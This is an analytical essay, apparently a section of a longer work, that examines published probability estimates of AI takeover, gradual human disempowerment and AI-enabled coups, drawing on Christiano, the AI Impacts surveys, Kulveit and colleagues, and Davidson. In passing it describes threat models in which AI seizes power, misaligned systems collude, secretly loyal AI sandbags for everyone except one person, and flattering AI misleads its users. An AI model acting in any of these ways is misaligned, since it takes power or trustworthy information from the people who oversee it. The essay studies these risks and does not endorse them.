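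At a lecture in Toronto two months later, he sounded more alarmed. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that he suggested AI might try to take over within three years. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as saying that building AI as quickly as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip". He also gave a chance of maybe 20% that within a year misaligned AI would leave people in the audience dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of "collateral damage". This estimate covers more than AI takeover, since a failed attempt could also cause a great deal of damage.

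In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on November 16, Patel (2026) asked Christiano directly about AI takeover. Christiano said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers went full speed ahead. He was choosing between two orders of magnitude, and his figure of 4% from two months earlier was already closer to 10% on that scale, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. His answer therefore doesn't show that his estimate had risen from 4% to 10%, though he did seem to have become more worried. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

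He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, assuming that the industry does not slow down. The 10% estimate for takeover allows for a slowdown, so dividing it by one third to get a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists would combine estimates that rest on different assumptions.

This doesn't show whether his 22% from 2023 has risen, because he could have kept the same total and decided that most of the danger would come sooner. The 2026 figures also cover only misaligned AI or loss of control, so they include no new estimate for the wars, dystopias and unwise commitments that made up more than half of his 46%.

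## 2022 and 2023: machine learning researchers are asked about loss of control

Carlsmith, Christiano and the researchers surveyed in 2021 all worked on AI risk. In 2022 and 2023, the research organization AI Impacts asked similar questions of people who publish machine learning research, most of whom do not study AI risk. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI. The answers about loss of control were higher, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe.

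### Who replied

A 2016 survey that AI Impacts helped to run asked how likely the long-run impact of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included more specific questions to find out what people meant by this. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied.

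Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe a much larger survey from October 2023. They found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. About 1,600 of the addresses did not work, and 2,778 of the remaining researchers replied, a response rate of 15%. In a small pilot, a $50 reward had substantially raised the response rate, so they offered it to everyone. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

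People who worry about AI may still have been more likely to reply, though only about 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes that respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little also gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

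Neither bias would explain why estimates were higher for loss of control than for AI catastrophe in general. The survey assigned the questions at random, so worried researchers could not choose which one to answer.

### The questions and the answers

The all-causes question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control question was the same, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in place of "future AI advances". In 2023 a third group got the all-causes question with "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wordings.

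| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI causes | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| All AI causes | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| All AI causes, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean was slightly lower with the 100-year deadline than without it, as it should be.

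The answers about loss of control are strange because no coherent forecaster could give a 10% chance to human extinction from loss of control and a 5% chance to extinction from all AI causes together. Extinction because humans cannot control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the probability for all AI causes must be at least as high.

Each researcher saw only one of the questions, so no individual is known to have given loss of control a higher probability than all causes. But if all the researchers had coherent views and the groups were alike, the median and mean for loss of control would be no higher than those for all causes. So either the groups differed by chance or the wording changed people's answers.

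### Chance, a vivid cause and round numbers

AI Impacts suggested after the 2022 survey that the result might be noise. That was plausible with only about 150 people in each group, but the same thing happened in 2023 with far more people. The 2023 means are 3.2 percentage points apart. If everyone had answered either 0% or 100%, the widest spread those means allow, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The real answers were less spread out, so the true probability is lower. Chance may have contributed to the gap, but it doesn't convincingly explain all of it.

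AI Impacts also suggested the representativeness heuristic as an explanation. People using this heuristic judge how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Someone might give a 1% chance that a particular bridge will collapse, but a 2% chance that an earthquake will make it collapse, because the earthquake makes the collapse easy to imagine. Similarly, the phrase "human inability to control" AI gives people a specific cause to imagine, while with "future AI advances" they have to think of the causes themselves. This explanation fits the results, but the survey did not test it by asking people what they had imagined.

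Some researchers may also have misread the questions. One in a hurry could have estimated the chance that humans lose control of AI and ignored whether this would lead to extinction or anything as bad. That would raise the answers about loss of control. Another might have counted a virus that a terrorist designed with AI as caused by the terrorist and not by "AI advances", which would lower the answers about all causes.

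Round numbers make the gap between the 2023 medians, 5% for all causes and 10% for loss of control, look bigger than it is. Of the people asked about all causes, 47% gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about loss of control. At most 3% of the all-causes group can have chosen a number between 5% and 10%, because a median of 5% means that at most half gave more than 5%, and 47% gave 10% or more. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of a group answers 10% or higher, which makes a difference of four percentage points between the groups look like a doubling of the risk.

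But rounding doesn't explain the gap between the means. Most likely, naming a cause raised the answers somewhat, and round numbers then exaggerated the effect in the medians.

### Other effects of wording

Almost all respondents also got the older question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The 2023 mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, far below the 16.2% for the all-causes question. It should have been at least as high, because extinction and permanent disempowerment are surely extremely bad, and assuming such powerful AI should if anything make them more likely. Thousands of people answered, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

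One possible reason is that respondents to the older question could raise their probability of catastrophe only by lowering that of another outcome. But the format was the same in 2022, when the means were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers' forecasts of AI progress varied even more with the wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should be close. The date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task also depended on the question format. It was 17 years away for people asked to name the year and 34 years away for people asked to give probabilities for fixed years.

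Grace and colleagues cite an even more extreme case from the organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One version included the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates in that version were nearly a million times lower than in the other.

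This could mean that a researcher who writes "5%" has a far smaller chance in mind. Grace doubts it, because someone whose real guess was one in a million would presumably round it to 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who hadn't, even though they had probably come across other small probabilities while doing so. Both arguments are reasonable, but AI Impacts has not tried the "1 in X" format on AI researchers.

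### Why subtraction fails

It is tempting to use the two questions as a divided estimate. If loss of control is one part of the risk, then subtracting it from the total should leave everything else, including power grabs, wars and terrorism. With the 2023 figures this gives:

- **Medians:** 5% − 10% = −5%
- **Means:** 16.2% − 19.4% = −3.2%

A probability cannot be negative. The 2022 means give −4.8%, so the larger survey did not solve the problem.

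A positive result would not have been reliable either. The two figures come from different people, and a change of wording can produce a gap about as large as the one between them. If the true remainder were 3%, a wording effect of a few percentage points could hide it or double it. Subtracting medians is also no more reliable than adding them.

The remainder might also contain very few power grabs. The all-causes question counts only extinction and disempowerment "of the human species". Under a permanent dictator almost everyone has lost power, but the dictator still belongs to the species, so some respondents may have decided that such a future didn't count. If most of them thought only of AI escaping human control, the two questions covered nearly the same futures. Coherent answers would then have been almost equal, and a small wording effect would have been enough to reverse their order.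 That would help explain the result, but it would also mean that even perfectly consistent answers might have left out most power grabs.

The loss-of-control question is also an imprecise measure of AI takeover, because it could cover AI systems that seize power, a chain of accidents, or a gradual loss of influence that ends with no one in control. Another part of the 2023 survey suggests that many respondents were not thinking of a deliberate seizure. It listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent considered less likely than not.

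The published figures do not separate extinction from disempowerment. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues released an early version of the 2023 results in January 2024, headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Grace acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

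She treats the answers as lower limits on the total risk, because researchers who give at least 5% when the question covers only 100 years, or only one cause, should give at least 5% to the total. An answer of 10% for loss of control should likewise mean at least 10% for the total, but researchers asked about the total gave 5%. The survey therefore supports the rough claim that a typical machine learning researcher put the risk at 5% or more, but not a breakdown of that risk.

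AI Impacts gave each version of the question to a different random group, which is a good way to test whether the wording affects answers. But to divide the risk into parts, a survey has to ask the same person about the total and each part, so that they can notice and correct contradictions.

### Concern about authoritarian rulers

The question closest to power grabs in the 2023 survey was about concern rather than probability. 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the same share as for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Only false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) scored higher.

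Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. Authoritarian control came third, and a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh. Near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless came ninth, and 47% of respondents considered it at least a substantial concern. This scenario resembles part of gradual disempowerment.

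These rankings don't show that researchers thought a power grab more likely than an AI takeover. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may cause concern because it seems likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Authoritarian rulers can also use AI to watch and censor people without seizing new power, so someone could be extremely concerned about this and still think an AI-enabled coup very unlikely. The survey didn't ask how likely authoritarian control was, or how likely it was to become permanent.

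### No newer figures

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. Grace wrote in October 2025 that they were "coming soon". They had still not appeared in March 2026, so the creator of a Manifold prediction market on the next survey's answer extended the market's deadline (*The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, 2024).

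Opinion may have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. But the two questions differ, and a researcher could want slower AI development because they fear AI takeover, power grabs or something else.

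## Why outcomes with no one in control seldom get a number

The surveys and estimates up to 2023 put outcomes with no one in control inside broader categories, such as the catastrophes other than takeover in Christiano's 46%. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues named the idea "gradual disempowerment" and argued for it in detail. They call it an existential risk, but in the main text of their paper they give no probability of their own and instead quote a 50% estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

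### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, cultures and states broadly serve people's interests today. People have some deliberate control through voting and choosing what to buy. Companies and governments also need people to do the work, and a government that treats them badly enough will run short of workers, soldiers and taxpayers. They think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

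In the economy, AI removes the protection by replacing workers. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better and more cheaply will lose business to one that doesn't. Economists often reply that people will always find work at some wage, since trading even with a much less productive partner can be profitable. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, answered this in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. He said that employing people has costs besides wages, which is why companies wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. He expects that once machines are more reliable, companies won't want to hire adults either, and letting a human surgeon operate will look reckless.

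Most people would then live on investments or government payments. They might be very comfortable for a long time, but Duvenaud doubts that owning assets would protect them forever. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Duvenaud repeats a suggestion by Allan Dafoe that Prussia started educating ordinary people in the 1700s, despite resistance from elites, because armies with muskets needed them. If so, military competition could also force rulers to stop investing in their people. Unemployed citizens would have plenty of time to campaign for larger payments, and Duvenaud expects governments to restrict protest because they could not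 stay stable otherwise. He mentions the Canadian truckers who parked in the capital for weeks to protest a vaccine requirement, a tactic that would be unavailable in an automated economy because people would not have trucks to park.

The cultural part of the argument is the least developed. In the past, a group whose beliefs harmed it badly enough tended to die out. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. Once machines produce most of what people read and watch, and increasingly exchange ideas with each other, beliefs that are terrible for humans could spread without harming the machines. People may also side with the machines. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in 2025, users who had formed close relationships with it protested so strongly that the company could not ignore them. Duvenaud does not call this disempowerment, since the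 users got what they wanted, but he expects similar attachments to lead people to campaign for AI systems to have resources and rights.

These losses can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and persuading the public. Governments that might have slowed them down now depend on their taxes, and voters who admire AI are less likely to demand limits. People therefore lose the means to repair the damage elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think this could continue until humans can't obtain even the resources they need to survive, without any AI system seeking power or disobeying an order.

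The feedback does not obviously have to run in this direction. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, argued in a comment on his post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state all start in reasonable condition, so they could equally keep each other healthy. People with money could pay for culture that is good for them and use their influence to keep the state on their side. He was replying to a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who worried most that the belief in handing power to AI as quickly as possible would prevail. Davidson conceded that ordinary economic competition would push culture toward that belief even if people kept their wealth.

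### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

Davidson's main objection is that if researchers have solved alignment, presidents and the heads of AI companies can have truthful, superhumanly capable AI assistants that warn them when they are about to lose everything. He says that only a few dozen people control the leading states and companies, and that cooperation is easier for them because they deal with each other repeatedly. He finds it plausible that ordinary citizens lose their influence while these few keep theirs, but that would be a concentration of power among humans, with those few still in control.

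He also thinks a slow problem is easier to fix. People could watch it develop and respond with far better tools than they have now, whereas an AI takeover or a coup may leave no time to respond. If AI systems are only moderately well aligned, millions of them could still spend years improving alignment while the economy is changing.

Duvenaud agrees with much of this, and told 80,000 Hours that aligned AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as can happen when countries drift into a world war. He also doubts that governments will let citizens have AI that fully serves their interests. A government that bans AI from helping terrorists may also ban it from helping people organize a very effective protest, and keep the unrestricted version for itself.

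The authors made several further arguments in the discussion under Davidson's post:

- Leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them.
- A leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such a deal would fall behind.
- Leaders who want to cooperate still have to agree on how to divide the gains.
- The safest AI may perform worse, so companies might not use a solution to alignment even if they had one.

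They also question whether the people nominally in charge would stay in charge. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who once had a large say in them and now has almost none. A government's AI systems might likewise serve the institution rather than the person who heads it. Davidson asked why that person wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. Another reader objected to the comparison because English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and Parliament's successful encroachment on their authority, which looks more like a violent takeover followed by prudent surrenders.

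The objection is strongest when the warning would be "you will die", and weaker when the leaders would live in luxury but the future would be much worse than it could have been. Davidson made this point himself when he tried to build the best case for the paper. In his version, companies sell AI that flatters its users because people pay for that, and the companies eventually deceive themselves about how truthful it is, so nobody gets the warning. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

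### The figures that exist

Critch gave the clearest estimate in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He put a 35% chance on humanity losing control of one of the first AGI systems and going extinct as a result. He put a further 50% on a slower route, in which people hand the planet over to AGI bit by bit after it arrives and then die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination. He placed most of the 50% between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

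He explained in the comments that the two figures don't overlap. If humans lose control of an early system and automated industry later kills them, that counts toward the 35%. The two figures therefore add up to an 85% chance that everyone is dead by 2050. By his estimates, if humanity gets through the arrival of AGI without the first disaster, it still has about a 77% chance of the second (50 out of the remaining 65).

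The 50% estimate covers only extinction. It excludes a future in which people live pleasantly but permanently without influence, even though no one is in control there either.

Duvenaud's figure is higher, but it is not an estimate of gradual disempowerment alone. In an interview, Rob Wiblin asked him to divide his probability of doom between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave a single range of 70% to 80%. By doom he meant that almost everything he values has been destroyed by 2100, whether or not people are dead. He had said earlier that the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a faster loss of control, such as a coup. His range therefore includes AI takeovers and perhaps power grabs.

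Two of his co-authors, Jan Kulveit and David Krueger, give no separate figure in the paper or in the authors' replies to Davidson.

Davidson gave a ratio instead of a probability. He guessed that futures in which all humans lose power even though alignment has been solved are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". He did not specify whether he meant less likely than each of those dangers or than both combined. For someone who gives each danger a 10% chance and treats them as mutually exclusive, his ratio would imply 1% on the first reading and 2% on the second.

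Critch thinks the gradual route is more likely than an early loss of control, while Davidson thinks it is far less likely than the alternatives. They differ partly because they count different outcomes. Davidson's ratio applies only where alignment has been solved, but Critch requires only that no early system escapes control and causes extinction. If mediocre AI systems slowly took over the economy without seeking power, and people eventually died out, Critch would count that outcome, but it would fall outside Davidson's ratio. Davidson also considered that case and was unsure whether it was plausible, so the two would still disagree if they counted the same outcomes.

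Forecasting sites offer little more. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes a Manifold market on how AI will kill everyone, if it does. The leading answer at the time was "Gradual resource monopolization / slow squeeze", ahead of an engineered pandemic. The market's odds, like the shares in the 2021 survey, assume that the catastrophe happens. A commenter on the post warned that traders can't profit from being right about extinction, so the market is a poll in which people with more play money get more votes. The leading answer could also cover slow AI takeovers, in which an AI system monopolizes resources on purpose.

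Other markets cover deaths or financial losses. For example, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* lists one that gave a 44% chance of a disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage before 2070. People could lose their influence over decades without a market like that resolving yes, particularly if the economy were booming.

### Why there are so few

Forecasters regularly predict slow changes such as population growth, as long as someone publishes a number they can check, so the lack of an obvious date can't be the main obstacle to forecasting a gradual process. Critch could give dates because he had chosen an endpoint that anyone would recognize, the death of the last human.

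The lack of a culprit doesn't explain much either. Of the scenarios in a 2021 survey of safety researchers, part 1 of "What failure looks like" is the closest to gradual disempowerment, and respondents gave it about as large a share of the risk as scenarios with an obvious culprit. People seem willing to put a number on such an outcome when it is listed as an option.

Researchers usually don't ask forecasters how likely these outcomes are. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes bad outcomes in terms of population decline, very low self-reported well-being or extinction. A healthy, contented population with no say in its future would meet none of these conditions. Better surveys would produce more figures, but their designers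 would first have to decide what counts as losing influence, which is much harder than adding an answer option.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours about plans to measure the problem with a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The plans involve two of his co-authors on the paper, Kulveit and Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting site Metaculus. But a change in most measures could be either a good sign or a bad one. Duvenaud had suggested watching for a fall in sexually transmitted diseases, because people who spend their lives alone in virtual reality would not catch them, but better medicine could cause the same fall. A politician who relies on AI may be getting more done for voters or may have stopped making decisions, and the two can look alike from outside for years. Even the share of national income that goes to humans might mislead, since hybrids of humans and AI could win the legal right to count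 as human.

A different problem is that these outcomes overlap with the other two. Davidson doesn't regard gradual disempowerment as a separate major risk, because he thinks its most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few humans in power, though he does find it useful for understanding those dangers. A forecaster can deal with overlap by adopting a rule, as Critch did when he assigned every early loss of control to the 35%. But a different rule would produce different numbers from the same expectations, and a forecaster without a rule, like Duvenaud in the interview, may find it easier not to divide the total.

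People also disagree about whether losing control would be bad. Duvenaud said his probability of doom would be only 5% to 10% if he valued a future in which competition flourished and very different beings had replaced humans. That is lower than his estimate of 70% to 80% only because he would judge the same expected events differently. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. Because of this disagreement, "doom" is a poor word for a survey question on the subject, but forecasters can still estimate whether people will lose control and let readers judge the result.

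The missing threshold is therefore the most serious obstacle, because nobody has yet found a measure that reliably distinguishes delegating decisions from losing control of them. Overlap between outcomes and disagreement over values make existing figures hard to compare, but a careful definition can deal with both.

### A question with a date and a threshold

Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* suggests how to begin. Metaculus built it with Bright Line Watch, a nonpartisan group that monitors American democracy, and it divides a vague worry into events that forecasters can check, such as whether a court refers officials for contempt. A question about gradual disempowerment could combine an official statistic with the judgment of experts:

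*On December 31, 2045, will employees' pay have been below 20% of US GDP in each of the five latest years with official figures, and will at least two thirds of a panel of 100 political scientists agree that voters can no longer change major government policies, and that no person, small group or AI system has seized control?*

The statistic measures whether the economy still needs people's work. The panel would distinguish a country where citizens have money but no influence from one like Norway, which Duvenaud praises for sharing its oil wealth through a strong democracy. Finally, it would exclude power grabs and AI takeovers.

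The question would still miss many ways of losing influence. Duvenaud mentions that many relatives of Saudi princes have little political freedom but hold well-paid jobs that involve little real work. If the US government gave everyone a job like that, pay could stay above 20% of GDP while people lost all their influence, and the answer would be no. The question would also miss a loss of influence that happened only in culture, in other countries or after 2045.

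A yes could also be wrong. The political scientists might miss an AI system that governs through a human front man, or rely on AI advisers for their answers. They also could not establish that the loss was permanent. If voters who had no influence in 2045 recovered it in 2060, the forecasters would have correctly predicted something bad, but not an existential catastrophe.

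## 2025: coups by humans are put on a par with AI takeover

The surveys and estimates of 2021 to 2023 included no separate probability for power grabs or for outcomes with no one in control. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* that the risk of one or a few people using AI to seize a country deserves about as much attention as AI takeover. They called this risk "alarmingly high" but gave no overall probability. In two podcast interviews that summer, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and in the second he gave AI takeover about the same probability.

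### Two threats with the same first step

In the post announcing *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson broke each threat into three steps:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

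Davidson called the risk of coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". A danger's importance depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is, so someone could agree with him and still think AI takeover several times as likely. He adds in a footnote that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the case for working on coups would be strong because so few people do. He also thinks that rule by one person might be worse than AI takeover, a view that Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards.

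AI takeover and a human coup are most alike when the coup relies on AI systems with secret loyalties. Davidson discussed this case in a July 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which The Cognitive Revolution published in transcript as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In both cases, AI systems help build a robot army, gain control of it and seize power. The main difference is whether they seek power because training went wrong or because a chief executive secretly gave them that goal.

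The parallel is weaker if several companies have equally capable AI. A flaw in common training methods could leave many companies with misaligned systems, which might then collude. But one chief executive building a secret loyalty into an AI is little evidence that others have done the same, and Davidson thinks people at many companies are less likely to join forces to seize power than misaligned systems are to collude. Having more AI developers should therefore reduce the risk of a coup more than the risk of AI takeover.

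### How AI could replace a coup leader's supporters

Coups can succeed with few soldiers. *AI-enabled coups* mentions one in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 that took 60 troops, and one in Ghana in 1981 that took ten. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson explained this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. If plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, and nobody objects, the army may well start to support them.

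Military coups rarely work in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be as well. Military robots would have whatever loyalties their developers gave them. Davidson thinks a plotter might need only 10% of the automated forces, as long as the rest do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

*AI-enabled coups* identifies three risk factors, the first of which is AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of an institution. These systems could replace the people even dictators depend on. This can start without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, a military hurries to buy robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will obey the head of state's illegal orders.

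The second risk factor is secret loyalties, which the fictional Nathan Reeves uses to seize the US government. The chief executive of an AI company could introduce them in the same way, years before the military bought weapons that the company's AI had designed. Military inspectors might not find them if that AI was much more advanced than their own.

The third is exclusive access, where a few people have far more powerful AI than anyone else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI can do AI research by itself, a few months could be a huge lead. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. The people in charge could use their AI to design weapons, hack military robots or outmaneuver political opponents.

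These risk factors make each other more likely. AI systems that do research and are openly loyal to one person can insert secret loyalties into other systems without any other human finding out. Secretly loyal systems can deliberately perform worse for everyone except one person, which gives that person exclusive access to their full capabilities. Multiplying separate estimates for the three factors as if they were independent would therefore give too low a probability of all three occurring together.

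### Where the 10% comes from

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10% if he had to "pluck a number", but called it "very made up". He added that his rough probability for AI takeover was about the same. Filan asked him to explain only the figure for coups, and Davidson gave no reasoning for the one for AI takeover.

Davidson began with developments he considered fairly likely. He expected a very small number of companies to develop superintelligent AI. Unless the government took a lot of control over how they used it, power would stay with company heads who faced few effective checks. Those people would probably use their AI to gain at least a little more influence. Davidson thought Elon Musk was already doing this by changing the instructions of his company's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views Musk liked.

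Two further steps seemed less likely to him. First, someone has to do something really egregious, such as ordering a secret loyalty. A company executive might find that a step too far, or the world might have introduced safeguards by then. Second, the plan has to work. Davidson would not put either step above 50%, and suggested 40% for each:

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

This gives 16%, although he had said 10%. He was only trying to show that the answer was in roughly that range, but the fairly likely developments could also explain the difference. He did not give them numbers. If the chance that they all happen is about 62%, the result is 10%:

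0.625 × 0.16 = 0.10

On this reading, the 16% is conditional on all the fairly likely developments.

The second 40% also covers three obstacles. Davidson expects a future military to use hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment, so a company's AI would have to help design them in a way that kept all of them under its control. The plotters would have to get this past military contractors and past security staff who are already worried about Chinese spies. They would also have to hide the evidence for years, because someone with a new testing method might discover the loyalty in an old copy of the model. If the plotters had a 60% chance of overcoming each obstacle, their chance of overcoming all three would be about 22% rather than 40%, and the product of the two steps would fall from 16% to about 9%. As with Carlsmith's six premises, the number of steps into which the estimate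 is divided may affect the result.

While explaining the figure, Davidson wondered whether it should be higher, because either a company or the executive branch could stage the coup and perhaps he should add the probabilities of the two routes. His description of the two 40% steps fits a company best. A president, as commander in chief, can openly ask for a loyal robot army, and Davidson thinks current law might allow it. A president therefore doesn't have to solve the technical problem of hiding the loyalty, but does have to overcome political opposition in public.

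With a 10% chance for each route, the total would be 20% if they could not both happen and 19% if they were independent. It would be lower if both tended to happen in the same futures, for instance because the same weak safeguards allowed both. With a 16% chance for each, the total could be as high as 32%. Davidson did not settle on a new number, so his figure is still 10%, but small changes to his argument could double or triple it.

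### The July figure and its 30 years

Davidson had given the same number in an interview a month earlier. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, introduced it with Davidson's estimates of about 10% for an AI-enabled coup within 30 years and about 2% for a coup without AI. Davidson gives both numbers in the transcript, but he also says "I'm thinking about the US here". The introduction leaves this out, so a listener could easily take the 10% as an estimate for the whole world.

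The interviewer, Gus Docker, chose the 30-year period, and Davidson answered "10% or something". The 2% was his guess of the risk from existing political trends without AI. He had in mind the kind of gradual erosion that turned Venezuela from a fairly healthy democracy into an authoritarian state. It is not entirely clear whether the 10% includes such coups. If it does, AI adds about eight percentage points to the risk. If it covers only coups that depend on AI, the total risk of a coup in the United States is probably a little above 10%.

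Davidson's August estimate has no deadline, but this makes little difference if most of the danger comes early, which is roughly what he expects. He thinks the world will pass through a dangerous period, and that within four years of the threat emerging it will probably be clear whether a coup will happen. If people then equip the government and the military with AI systems that protect the balance of power, a coup could become impossible unless most people wanted one. The July and August figures can both be right if the dangerous period falls within the next 30 years.

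Docker also asked about the next five years. Davidson called the question "really tough" and gave no number. He said he would see no risk over such a short period if it weren't for the possibility that AI starts to automate AI research and improves very quickly.

### One country is not the world

Davidson's two August figures imply a takeover-to-power-grab ratio (the probability of AI takeover divided by that of a power grab) of 1. But his coup figure covers only the United States, while "AI takeover" usually means takeover of the whole world. Comparing the two properly would require knowing how likely a US coup is to lead to control of the world.

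*AI-enabled coups* treats this as a real possibility, because rapid progress could give the leading country an enormous advantage over all others. Davidson told AXRP that a coup would make the United States more likely to use such an advantage ruthlessly. Without a coup, many groups would share power, and some of them care about democracy, trade and allies such as the United Kingdom. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. A dictator could force them to charge extortionate prices, which other countries would have to pay if they had no other source of powerful AI.

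Davidson did not say how likely a coup in the United States was to lead to world domination. If half of such coups did, his 10% chance of a coup would imply a 5% chance of a global power grab that began there, and AI takeover would be twice as likely. If one in five did, the chance would be 2%, and AI takeover would be five times as likely.

Davidson also sees a very large risk of power grabs in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders have removed many of the checks on their power. The chance of an AI-enabled coup in at least one major country should therefore be well above 10%. These coups would be terrible for the people living there, but he thinks a dictator in a weaker country would be less likely to shape humanity's long-term future. So the chance of a coup that leads to a global dictatorship may be below 10%.

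### How each risk affects the other

A commenter on the announcement objected to Davidson's footnote about a human takeover being a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. The commenter argued that if this were true, and if a coup prevented AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful AI, then a coup might be one of the better outcomes and trying to prevent it could make things worse. This argument assumed that a coup was as likely to replace an AI takeover as it was to replace a future with no takeover.

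Finnveden, one of the report's three authors, agreed that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, but he rejected the assumption about which futures coups would replace. He pointed out that a coup leader has to rely on AI that people can't easily check. If that AI is misaligned, the leader has made it very easy for the AI to keep the power for itself. A leader who does end up in charge therefore probably had well-aligned AI, so an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

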